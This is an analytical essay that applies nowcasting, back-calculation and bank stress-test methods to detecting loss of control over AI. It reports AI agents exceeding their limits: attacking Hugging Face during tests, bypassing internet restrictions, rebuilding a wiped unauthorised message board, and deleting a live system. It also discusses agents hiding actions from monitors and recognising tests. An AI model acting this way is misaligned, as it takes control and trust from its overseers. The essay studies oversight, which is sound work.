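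Europe's early COVID-19 cases grew eightfold in about nine days. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it takes a year to grow that much. At this rate, it would barely grow in 15 days, the longest that the EU's AI Act allows for reporting a serious incident, according to Shaffer Shane and his colleagues. But over the two years that a law might take to prepare and enforce, it would grow 64-fold.

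The comparison leaves out how capability relates to harm. Eight times as many infections lead to roughly eight times as many deaths if hospitals can cope, but nobody has shown that models with a time horizon eight times as long escape human control eight times as often. The increase could be larger or smaller. Nobody knows whether there is a time horizon beyond which people could no longer regain control, or how long it would be.

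AI capability also reaches the public in steps. A virus spreads a little further every day, whereas a new model may become available to millions of people on the day of its release. Its developer may already have used it internally for months. In that case, the detection delay starts at the first internal use, and publishing evaluations faster would remove only part of it.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The incidents of 2026 make that plausible, but testing it would require measuring detection over time and comparing it with the time horizon. One could measure what share of deliberately planted violations a company's monitors catch, and how quickly.

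Finally, a single incident can develop much faster than capabilities improve. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. At METR's four-month doubling time, capabilities would grow by less than 2 per cent in that period. People trying to stop an attack need to know how quickly the agents are gaining access to new systems or recruiting other agents, and they would have to measure this in hours.

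## Can a hidden present state be estimated before it shows?

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of a quantity from late and incomplete data. Actuaries developed the usual method for insurance claims, which can arrive long after the accident, and epidemiologists adapted it for disease.

### Filling in the reporting triangle

Suppose a health department receives 25 per cent of case reports on the day patients fall ill, 40 per cent one day later, 20 per cent two days later and the remaining 15 per cent three days later. The table shows what the department would know on Thursday evening.

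| Patients fell ill on | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Reports so far | Usual share by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 25 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 30 | 48 | 24 | | 102 | 85% | 120 |
| Wednesday | 35 | 56 | | | 91 | 65% | 140 |
| Thursday | 40 | | | | 40 | 25% | 160 |

Statisticians call this table a reporting triangle because its filled cells form a triangle. In the reports so far, the outbreak looks as if it is collapsing, although cases are rising by 20 a day. To correct for the delay, the department divides each day's reports by the share that has usually arrived by then. For Thursday, it divides 40 reports by 0.25, which gives an estimate of 160 cases.

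*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package that makes this correction. The package estimates the usual shares from recent data, then repeats the calculation for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, to measure its typical error. Most health agencies that could use such a method still publish uncorrected figures or leave out the latest days.

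Even if the usual share is exactly right, the number of reports that arrive on the first day varies by chance. In this example, that variation makes Thursday's estimate uncertain by about 43 cases either way.

A change in the delay can cause a larger error. If hospitals become so busy that only 15 per cent of reports arrive on the same day, 160 cases produce 24 reports and an estimate of 96. The department would think that cases had fallen by almost a third since Wednesday. If a new computer system raises the share to 40 per cent, the estimate for the same 160 cases rises to 256. On the day, the department can't tell from the data alone whether 24 reports mean 96 cases at the usual reporting speed or 160 at a slower one.

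### How well did nowcasts work in real time?

In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (2023), Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues compared eight methods every day from November 2021 to April 2022. They published their criteria in advance, and the teams had to submit estimates before anyone knew the final figures.

At the time, Germany linked its restrictions to the number of people per 100,000 who had tested positive in the past week and gone to hospital, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. Officials used the first published figure, which included only 50 to 60 per cent of the patients eventually counted. The share was above 75 per cent in Bremen but below 50 per cent in Saxony. A first figure of 3 could therefore mean a final figure below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the second threshold, in Saxony.

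Most of the methods reduced the error in the uncorrected national figures by about 80 per cent, and the best reduced it by about 90 per cent. An average of all the methods did best for the most recent days. But nearly all the methods gave ranges that were too narrow, so the final value fell outside them too often. Most ignored delays longer than about 40 days, although more than 3 per cent of patients were still missing from the figures after 70 days. The two teams that based their ranges on their own past errors estimated the uncertainty best.

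The largest failures came when reporting changed suddenly. In November 2021, hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed, reports slowed, and most estimates were too low. The researchers posted a warning about this on their website. National estimates were also too low after the Easter weekend of 2022. Estimates for Bremen were too high in January because officials later deleted incorrect entries.

The most accurate method predicted hospital admissions from the number of positive tests, so it overestimated them when the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) lets the reporting delay vary over time, which should help with gradual changes but helps less with sudden ones.

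Governments may be able to control an epidemic without knowing its exact size. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated 400 epidemics with widely different reproduction numbers and delays. When a rule adjusted restrictions every two weeks in response to hospital figures, the number of people infected at any one time eventually stayed below 550 in every run. With a fixed schedule of restrictions, that number passed 13,500 in 40 per cent of runs.

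The rule works even if the share of infections that the figures capture is unknown, as long as that share stays roughly constant. Speed mattered more, since infections swung up and down when the researchers allowed changes only every four weeks. The simulations assume that the strictest measures can stop the virus from spreading, which isn't always true.

### Working back from diagnoses to infections

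A nowcast of AIDS diagnoses would still miss people who have HIV but haven't fallen ill. Back-calculation estimates past infections from later diagnoses and the usual time between the two. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, trace its use for HIV to the statistician Ron Brookmeyer and his colleagues. The basic equation is

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ I(s) f(t − s) ds

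Here I(s) is the rate of new infections at time s, and A(t) is the rate of new AIDS cases at time t. The function f describes how likely people are to develop AIDS after each delay from infection. Researchers know A from medical records and f from studies that follow infected people, so they look for the I that best explains A.

For example, suppose that 10 per cent of people develop AIDS one period after catching HIV, 30 per cent two periods after and 60 per cent three periods after. A country records 10 AIDS diagnoses in period 2, 50 in period 3 and 160 in period 4.

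| Period | Diagnoses | Explained by infections already estimated | Left to explain | Infections one period earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| 4 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 400 |

By period 4 the country has had 220 cases of AIDS, but at least 700 people have caught HIV. The latest estimate, for period 3, is fragile, since ten more diagnoses in period 4 would raise it from 400 infections to 500. The diagnoses contain no information about infections in period 4, because nobody infected then has had time to fall ill. Researchers often assume that infections follow a fairly smooth curve, so that random changes in diagnoses don't cause wild swings in the estimates.

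*Progress towards HIV transmission elimination targets*, a Scottish analysis, gives less certain estimates for more recent years. It estimates 258 new infections in 2010, with a 95 per cent interval of 240 to 273. For 2021 it estimates 52, with an interval of 42 to 114, so the upper limit is more than twice the estimate.

Back-calculation also goes wrong if the incubation period changes. Antiretroviral drugs delayed AIDS, so diagnoses could fall even if infections didn't. CDC's *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* relied on this method and on extending past trends. When the trend in American AIDS cases changed, CDC thought treatment or an earlier fall in infections among gay men could have contributed, but could not say how much each did.

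Early forecasts of AIDS cases were often far too high. *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.* found that the main reason was a considerable fall in new infections, and it found no evidence that treatment explained the errors. AIDS diagnoses are slow to reflect a recent fall in infections.

Later methods also used HIV tests and counts of CD4 cells, immune cells that HIV gradually destroys. A low count suggests that someone has had the virus for years, which helps to date the infection before AIDS develops. With several decades of data, *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections* (Bosh, Hall and colleagues, 2021) could estimate past infections more precisely than anyone could have at the time. It put new American infections at 20,000 in 1981 and at a peak of 130,400 in both 1984 and 1985.

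### Sampling people and sewage

Random testing avoids the need to guess what share of infected people seek a test. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics picked households at random and asked their members to take swabs whether or not they felt ill. According to *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England*, the plan for October 2020 was to test 150,000 people in England every two weeks. If 2 per cent of people in a region had the virus, the survey could measure this to within about half a percentage point. At 0.1 per cent, the margin of error was as large as the figure itself, so even a survey this large gives an imprecise estimate at the very start of an outbreak.

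In *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom*, McCabe, Danelian and colleagues (2024) estimated the reproduction number and growth rate from the ONS survey results alone. Their estimates explained up to 77 per cent of the variation in the government's official ones, which combined as many as 14 models, and showed changes in trend earlier. The two sets are not independent, because two of the government's models also used the survey. McCabe and colleagues fitted their curve afterwards to several years of data, and in real time their estimates for the most recent dates would have been less certain. The survey started in England on 27 April 2020, too late to settle whether infections were already falling before the first lockdown.

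Sewage is a cheaper sample and includes people who never take a test. About half of infected people shed the virus's genetic material in their faeces. *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning* (Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues, 2026) compared virus levels at 19 Swedish treatment plants with reported cases from July 2023 to December 2024. The two moved closely together, but the sewage levels gave no consistent early warning. During one seven-week rise in cases, the national correlation between sewage levels and cases was 0.99 in the same week and only 0.64 with cases a week later.

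Other studies found more of a lead. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* reports that sewage data predicted hospital admissions ten days ahead, and better than case counts did. The difference may be partly because people go to hospital later than they test positive, so sewage data can lead admissions by longer than they lead cases. Most of the Swedish plants also took only one sample a week, which could hide a lead of a few days. Ohlson and colleagues judged the sewage data against reported cases, so they would have counted a real rise that testing missed as a false alarm.

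### From a bad scenario to a bank's capital

A stress test calculates how an institution or system would fare under a specified bad scenario, such as a deep recession. To test a bank, regulators estimate the losses the scenario would cause on each type of loan and subtract them from the bank's income and capital.

Suppose that a bank has $8 billion of capital and expects to earn $5 billion over two years before loan losses.

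| Type of loan | Amount, $ billion | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 50 | 6% | 3.0 |
| Business loans | 30 | 8% | 2.4 |
| Credit cards | 20 | 18% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100 | | 9.0 |

The bank loses $4 billion overall, and its capital falls to $4 billion. If its assets count as $80 billion under the capital rules, its capital is 5 per cent of assets. If the minimum is 6 per cent, the bank must raise $0.8 billion. But if the regulator had assumed that only 3 per cent of mortgage lending would be lost, capital would have fallen only to $5.5 billion, or 6.9 per cent, and the bank would have passed.

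In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other American regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the groups to add a total of about $75 billion of capital. They published each group's results, and the Treasury promised to provide capital if private investors would not. Revealing a weakness was therefore less dangerous, because investors knew how the shortfall would be filled. The regulators' "more adverse" scenario wasn't especially harsh. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3 per cent.

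European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed in July, but by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The government took control of Allied Irish in December. In July 2011 a new regulator, the European Banking Authority, tested 90 banks and failed eight. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with projected capital of about twice the required level, but needed a government rescue in October.

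The European tests were weakest on the most serious risks. Investors feared that Greece and other governments might default, but the 2010 test applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, not to the larger amount they planned to keep. Dexia also depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and a test of capital doesn't show whether lenders will renew their loans. The 2011 results did list each bank's government bonds by country, so investors could calculate the effect of a default themselves.

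### A scenario that moved the wrong way

The American tests had a similar gap before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 combined a severe recession with falling interest rates, as in the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In that scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to about 0.75 per cent, roughly half its level at the end of 2021. On the simplified Silicon Valley Bank balance sheet described earlier, a fall of 0.75 percentage points would have meant a gain of about $5.7 billion instead of a loss.

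The bank was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024, because of its size and the timetable for banks that had recently grown. Even a scenario with rising rates might not have exposed the problem, because a test that followed the usual capital rules would have left out the same bond losses as the bank's reported capital did. Regulators would have needed to change both the scenario and the way they measured capital.

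### Does publishing the models invite gaming?

For years the Federal Reserve published its stress-test scenarios but kept many details of its loss models private. Suppose two types of loan would each lose 10 per cent in a recession, but the regulator's model wrongly predicts 6 per cent for one of them. A bank that knows this can move $20 billion from the other type into that one, which cuts its projected losses by $0.8 billion without making it any safer. If many banks do the same, the model's mistake becomes a weakness of the whole banking system. The test would then create a form of adversarial delay, because banks would move their assets to where the regulator is least able to see the risk.

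Banks argue that secrecy about the Federal Reserve's stress-test models makes their capital requirements unpredictable and prevents outsiders from finding errors. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and invite comments on them and on its scenarios. Michael Barr, a member of its board, voted against the proposal, partly because he thought it would make the test easier for banks to game. In February 2026 the board kept existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could base new ones on models revised after public comment.

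Outside scrutiny might well have led someone to question a scenario in which interest rates only fell. The risk that banks will game the tests is greatest if regulators leave a published model unchanged for years. Regulators could reduce that risk by updating the models often and choosing scenarios only after banks can no longer change the balance sheets under test.

Another proposal, from April 2025, would average test results from two consecutive years to make capital requirements more stable. This would also slow the response to a new risk. If a test showed that a bank's extra capital requirement should rise from 3 to 5 per cent, the bank would need only 4 per cent in the first year.

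### Warning levels for AI

Several proposals for detecting loss of control over AI resemble these methods, though none yet has the data that nowcasting needs. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a scheme based on indications and warning, an approach from intelligence work. Its indicators are worrying types of behaviour, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission. An indication is documented evidence that such behaviour has happened. The warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of the means of control).

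In August 2026, IST rated that summer's incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2. An incident reaches this level when it moves from a test environment to real systems and several indications point to the same indicator, in this case acquiring resources without permission. The rating involves some judgement because the agents were carrying out tests when they reached real systems. IST counted this as happening in deployment, but someone who saw the incidents mainly as badly run tests might choose a lower level.

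The scheme rates disclosed incidents, so the rating can be months out of date. To estimate the present level, researchers would need to know how long incidents usually take to come to light. If half of them surfaced within three months, four known incidents from three months ago would suggest that eight had actually happened then. Researchers have only a handful of dated cases so far, and the delays range from days at Hugging Face to more than three months for Anthropic's earliest breach.

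Even a longer list would omit incidents that nobody ever discovers. Discovery delays also changed suddenly when the Hugging Face attack prompted companies to search their old records. A nowcast based on the earlier delays would have been wrong about the resulting burst of discoveries, much as the German nowcasts were wrong about the Easter weekend. IST asks what a standard disclosure form should contain. A reporting triangle would need at least the date each incident began and the date someone noticed it.

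In April and June 2025, IST also ran exercises closer to a stress test, in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Unlike a bank stress test, which produces a capital figure, the exercises had no agreed measure of how much a company could withstand. A test could measure this by comparing how long staff take to find and stop an agent with how long the agent needs to reach systems they can't shut down.

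### Watching from outside the companies

*Signals in the Noise*, the June 2026 study of how to use open sources to detect loss of control, relies on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and investigations of weapons programmes. It considers two scenarios. In the first, an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself. In the second, an agent that an organisation has legitimately installed goes beyond its task. The study gives priority to the second because it requires no new capabilities. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix and decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

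The study lists 12 kinds of evidence and rates how practical and useful each would be. The table shows some of them.

| Evidence | How feasible to collect | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users share publicly | High | High |
| An agent doing far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies on other systems | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
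| Activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low, as it is easy to imitate |

Shared conversations are the closest thing to case reports, and they have the same reporting biases as the Loss of Control Observatory's counts. Monitoring network traffic is more like testing sewage for a virus, because it could reveal activity that nobody has reported. Advanced agents that rely on a few large cloud companies for computing power have to send their requests through those companies. But a rise in traffic could mean that more people are using AI, and nobody has shown what traffic from an escaped agent would look like.

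The study is inconsistent about who could monitor this traffic. It says outsiders could do so without privileged access, but also that the companies able to see the traffic are not the ones looking for AI safety risks, and it calls for agreements to share their data. It accepts that monitoring open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is inside companies, and models running on private computers leave fewer traces. Nobody has tested the proposed methods on a confirmed case of loss of control as the study defines it.

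### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside an AI company could see more of this evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed independent evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

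Such evaluators could do for AI what the ONS survey did for COVID-19. AI companies can keep records of what their agents do, so evaluators could check a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained about them. This would give the failure rate that the Observatory could not calculate.

The sample would have to be large. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six that involved unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, evaluators who checked 1,000 runs at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding no such run, and would need to check about 70,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Software could do most of the reading, with people checking a sample of its decisions. Evaluators could also check more of the riskiest runs. IST found that the summer's incidents all involved agents with some safeguards switched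 off, no live monitoring and a route to the internet.

Even with a random sample of sessions, reviewers still have to recognise misconduct in the record. A nasal swab detects the virus whether or not the patient wants to hide it, but an agent might leave a misleading account of what it did. Evaluators could plant violations on known dates to measure how often reviewers miss them and how long they take to find the others. This would supply the missing delay distribution, at least for violations that resemble the planted ones. A model that deliberately hid its actions could take longer to catch.

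Embedded evaluators could also run stress tests, though the results could mislead them if models recognised the test. As with the banks, the usefulness of the tests would depend heavily on who chose the scenario. If a company could rule out tests in which its monitoring failed, evaluators would learn little from a good result about the situation in which people most need to regain control. The evaluators would need the right to choose the sample and scenarios, and to publish their findings without waiting for the company to finish its investigation.

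## Which features of these cases carry over to AI, and which do not?

Any two disasters resemble each other in some ways, so overall likeness proves little. The case for learning about AI from pandemics, ozone and banks depends on four more specific premises:

1. The danger compounds, or at least accumulates.
2. Its signs arrive late.
3. People respond slowly.
4. People cannot undo some of the losses.

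If all four premises hold, people could pass the point of no return with AI before they act. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 24 per cent. But the premises are probably linked, since AI that improved very quickly would also leave less time to check it and respond.

### Does the danger compound?

Infections cause more infections, and an insolvent bank's losses grow because it pays interest on money it has already lost. AI capability has been doubling every few months, but nobody has shown that loss of control also grows exponentially.

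The most likely source of compounding is AI that does AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this could bring forward cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control, and leave less time to agree on slowing down. Threats might also advance faster than defences, and people's oversight of the research might weaken. But the paper notes that AI may far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time.

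The danger can become serious without compounding. CFCs harmed the ozone layer because they built up in the air, and some researchers expect people to lose control of AI through a similar build-up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, quotes Krook's prediction of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that ends with people leaving most decisions to AI systems and no longer challenging them.

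In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how this could start in ordinary organisations. They argue that people give control away one task at a time, rather than AI taking it from them. An AI agent keeps following its instructions after the person who wrote them has moved to another job. In one survey, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was for a company that sells control tools, so Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

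Simple accumulation is easier to stop than compounding. An organisation that starts 100 agents a month and retires none has 1,200 after a year. If each agent instead expires after three months and nobody renews any, the organisation never has more than 300. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such expiry dates and a named owner for each agent.

### Do the signs arrive late?

Developers can record everything an AI agent does, whereas a virus leaves no record of whom it infects. The delays in 2026 happened mostly because people did not look at the records or misjudged what they saw. Even a deliberate search can take more than one attempt. Anthropic found three breaches in its old test runs and later reported a fourth.

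Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to measure this kind of delay by publishing how long each new model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Their warning sign is "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases its next model before anyone has resolved serious doubts about the last one.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and has one review team, which needs six months per model. The team finishes reviewing the first model six months after it is ready, and the sixth model 16 months after it is ready. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready. The company would have to either wait for the review or build on a model nobody had fully checked.

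Neither number shows that a model is safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. Companies could also manipulate the figures, for instance by recording a later start to building than the real one, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to do the timing.

### Would gradual progress give people time to respond?

One hope about gradual AI progress is that people will learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. In 2020, AI safety researchers debated whether the response to COVID-19 had shown this hope to be naive. Governments had experience of earlier epidemics such as SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's warning while the new virus spread in China. Most still failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and some people were comparing the virus to flu as late as March. Some researchers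 concluded that gradual AI progress might not be much safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improved.

Others thought the comparison was too pessimistic. Most governments took about two months to act, which was too slow for COVID-19 but might be fast enough for AI if the warning signs appeared years ahead. The pandemic also brought unfamiliar problems, such as worldwide mask shortages. With AI, the reasons a system pursues the wrong goals may change less as systems improve, so a solution found on a weak system might also work on a strong one. Developers can also decide not to release a dangerous system, whereas nobody can prevent every new virus.

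A longer warning may never create the sense of crisis that forces governments to decide. Even if AI's effects are visible everywhere, people might draw the wrong conclusion from them. For example, someone whose household robot has always behaved well could reasonably, but mistakenly, dismiss warnings about more powerful systems.

Later stages of the pandemic gave mixed evidence on whether governments learn. Britain was slow to lock down against the Alpha variant, partly because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Governments generally reacted faster to Omicron, but some banned travel after the variant was already spreading at home. Experience seems to help most when the new threat resembles the last one.

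*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* looks back on the whole pandemic and predicts a middling outcome for gradual AI progress, on the grounds that crises rarely end in the best or worst possible way. It says governments would need to be far more competent for AI policy to help. It also expects that artificial general intelligence, like the virus, would be impossible to get rid of once it existed, even after millions of deaths. One reader replied that the median outcome could still be a disaster, as it would be if there were a 97 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone or do something worse.

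### Does AI spread slowly enough for society to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that society will have decades to adapt to AI. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Electric power, for example, took nearly 40 years to produce large productivity gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

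Headline figures can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Safety concerns also slow adoption in fields such as medicine. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so people have many chances to intervene however fast the technology improves. They also think people can keep control of AI without first working out how to give it the right goals.

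The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that control alone is enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have failed or soon will, including that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events.

Existing data do not show how quickly AI will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that barriers are low. But AI has had no visible effect on the whole economy, which suggests that barriers are high, unless companies are still reorganising and the gains will come later. Unlike electric motors, future AI systems might also help organisations overcome the obstacles to using them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is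 too short for the difficult parts of adoption to begin. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

The speed of adoption may matter less for loss of control than either side suggests. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on protecting vulnerable targets such as hospitals and power grids.

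The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the public had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet is already deployment. But then deployment can begin inside a developer's own network, and the decades that factories need to reorganise offer no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

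### What would it mean to stop AI?

People who call for AI to stop may have different interventions in mind, and as with warming, what is already committed depends on the intervention.

| What stops | What it prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | More capable models | All use of existing models |
| Release to customers | New users and new uses | Use inside the company, and copies that others already hold |
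| Systems that are running | Further actions by the agents people shut down | Copies elsewhere, and the effects of what the agents have already done |

A ban on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. Shutting them down would have stopped only that group, not the next one to take the same test.

AI developers showed in August and September 2026 that they can stop some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking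 abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By the 25th, it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

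The September response took days, which counts against the premise that people always respond slowly. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and would decide when it was safe to restart. The pauses don't show whether it would have stopped if a rival had been about to overtake it, whether anyone else could have made it stop, or whether people could shut down a system that was trying to prevent them.

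A short pause at one company has limited effect on the general pace of AI development. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8 per cent in two weeks. When COVID-19 infections were doubling every three days, stopping their growth for two weeks would have prevented a 25-fold increase. A short pause in AI training is useful mainly because it gives people time to fix a known fault.

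### Who has the authority to stop it?

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish being technically able to stop an AI system from having someone who can decide to stop it. Under Anthropic's published rules, its models must never resist being shut down, but that requirement does not determine who gives the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues define people as having control only if identifiable individuals can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and must answer for failing to act.

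They ask every developer to name the person who can halt training, a release or a running agent, and to show that someone has used or tested that power. A company that has never stopped anything should admit it. This would take few resources and would not require companies to slow down, so one company could do it without waiting for the others.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could examine the companies' work, but Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find any company that had said who outside it can stop that work. They compare this with bank supervision. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw a licence. They suggest giving AI supervisors similar powers, first by contract and later by law. These supervisors could block very large training runs,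 releases of highly capable models and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

Having the power to intervene is not enough, as Credit Suisse's collapse in 2023 showed. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. American thrift regulators also held back in the 1980s. A power to stop AI could likewise go unused if its holder expected to be blamed for every false alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that theory cannot establish that their proposals will work, and no developer has yet tried them in full.

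### Can people undo the losses?

People have contained the known AI incidents, and most of the harm was limited. Permanent loss of control has not happened, so the evidence for it is theoretical. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the Hugging Face incident offers no assurance that people can control more capable systems.

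Publishing a model is a clearer example of an irreversible step, because a company cannot recall the copies once people have downloaded them. The copies do not decay as CFCs do, though they need suitable hardware to run. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If they are right, a company that withheld a dangerous capability would give others only a few months to prepare.

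People can also become dependent on systems that they could technically switch off. A hospital that has rebuilt its work around an AI system might have no staff left who know how to manage without it. Its position would then resemble the economic delay in climate policy, where power stations keep running because replacing them is expensive. This kind of commitment can be reversed, but doing so takes longer and costs more with each year of delay.

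### Incentives and sudden shifts

AI companies have reasons to overlook problems, as thrifts and their regulators did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news site, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, so a long pause would leave the company paying for computers it could not fully use. Any company that paused alone would also risk falling behind its rivals.

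AI companies resemble the thrifts only in part. Thrift executives did not publicise their insolvency, but in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast, or agreed with people who said so, and some of their researchers gave stark warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. Still, it is easier for a company to be open about a general danger than about a particular fault in a product it is about to sell.

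In a bank run, depositors can switch from calm to panic together because each one watches the others. AI agents might also change their behaviour together, either because they communicate, as the agents did before the Hugging Face attack, or because they are copies of the same model.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in a given situation. If their failures are independent, about ten will break it, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If they all share one hidden flaw, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will break it and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but in the second a long record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence about the worst case. Real agents probably fall between the two, and nobody has measured where.

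### An opponent that can plan

The largest difference from most of the older cases is that an AI system might anticipate what people will do. A virus evolves, but it cannot read a health department's plans. When OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had set up without permission, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. This shows that removing one route may achieve little if agents still have a reason to look for another, though it does not mean the agents had a long-term plan to escape control.

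The UN panel has warned that today's safeguards may stop working once AI systems can understand and plan around them. If so, a safeguard's past success would be a poor guide to its future success. The warning also weakens the argument that people can learn from less capable AI, because the ability to conceal bad behaviour might improve while its causes stay the same.

Fraud and the illicit production of CFC-11 are better comparisons here. In both cases, people adapted to the rules but still left evidence. People can also use AI for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan note that software for finding security flaws has outperformed people for years, and that defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet.

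AI also lacks the long record that exists for banks and epidemics. Researchers can compare thousands of bank failures with banks that survived, but they have no case of permanent loss of control over an AI system and only a few well-documented near misses.

### Did these cases come to mind because they ended badly?

COVID-19 and the 2008 crisis are famous because they did so much damage. If many other problems that people noticed late turned out to be harmless, looking only at disasters exaggerates the danger of late detection.

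Studying only disasters cannot show us how often late detection leads to disaster. Suppose 100 hidden problems arise and ten become disasters, eight of them after late detection. The share of late detections that end in disaster depends on how many of the other 90 problems were also detected late. It is 13 per cent if 54 were, and 47 per cent if only nine were.

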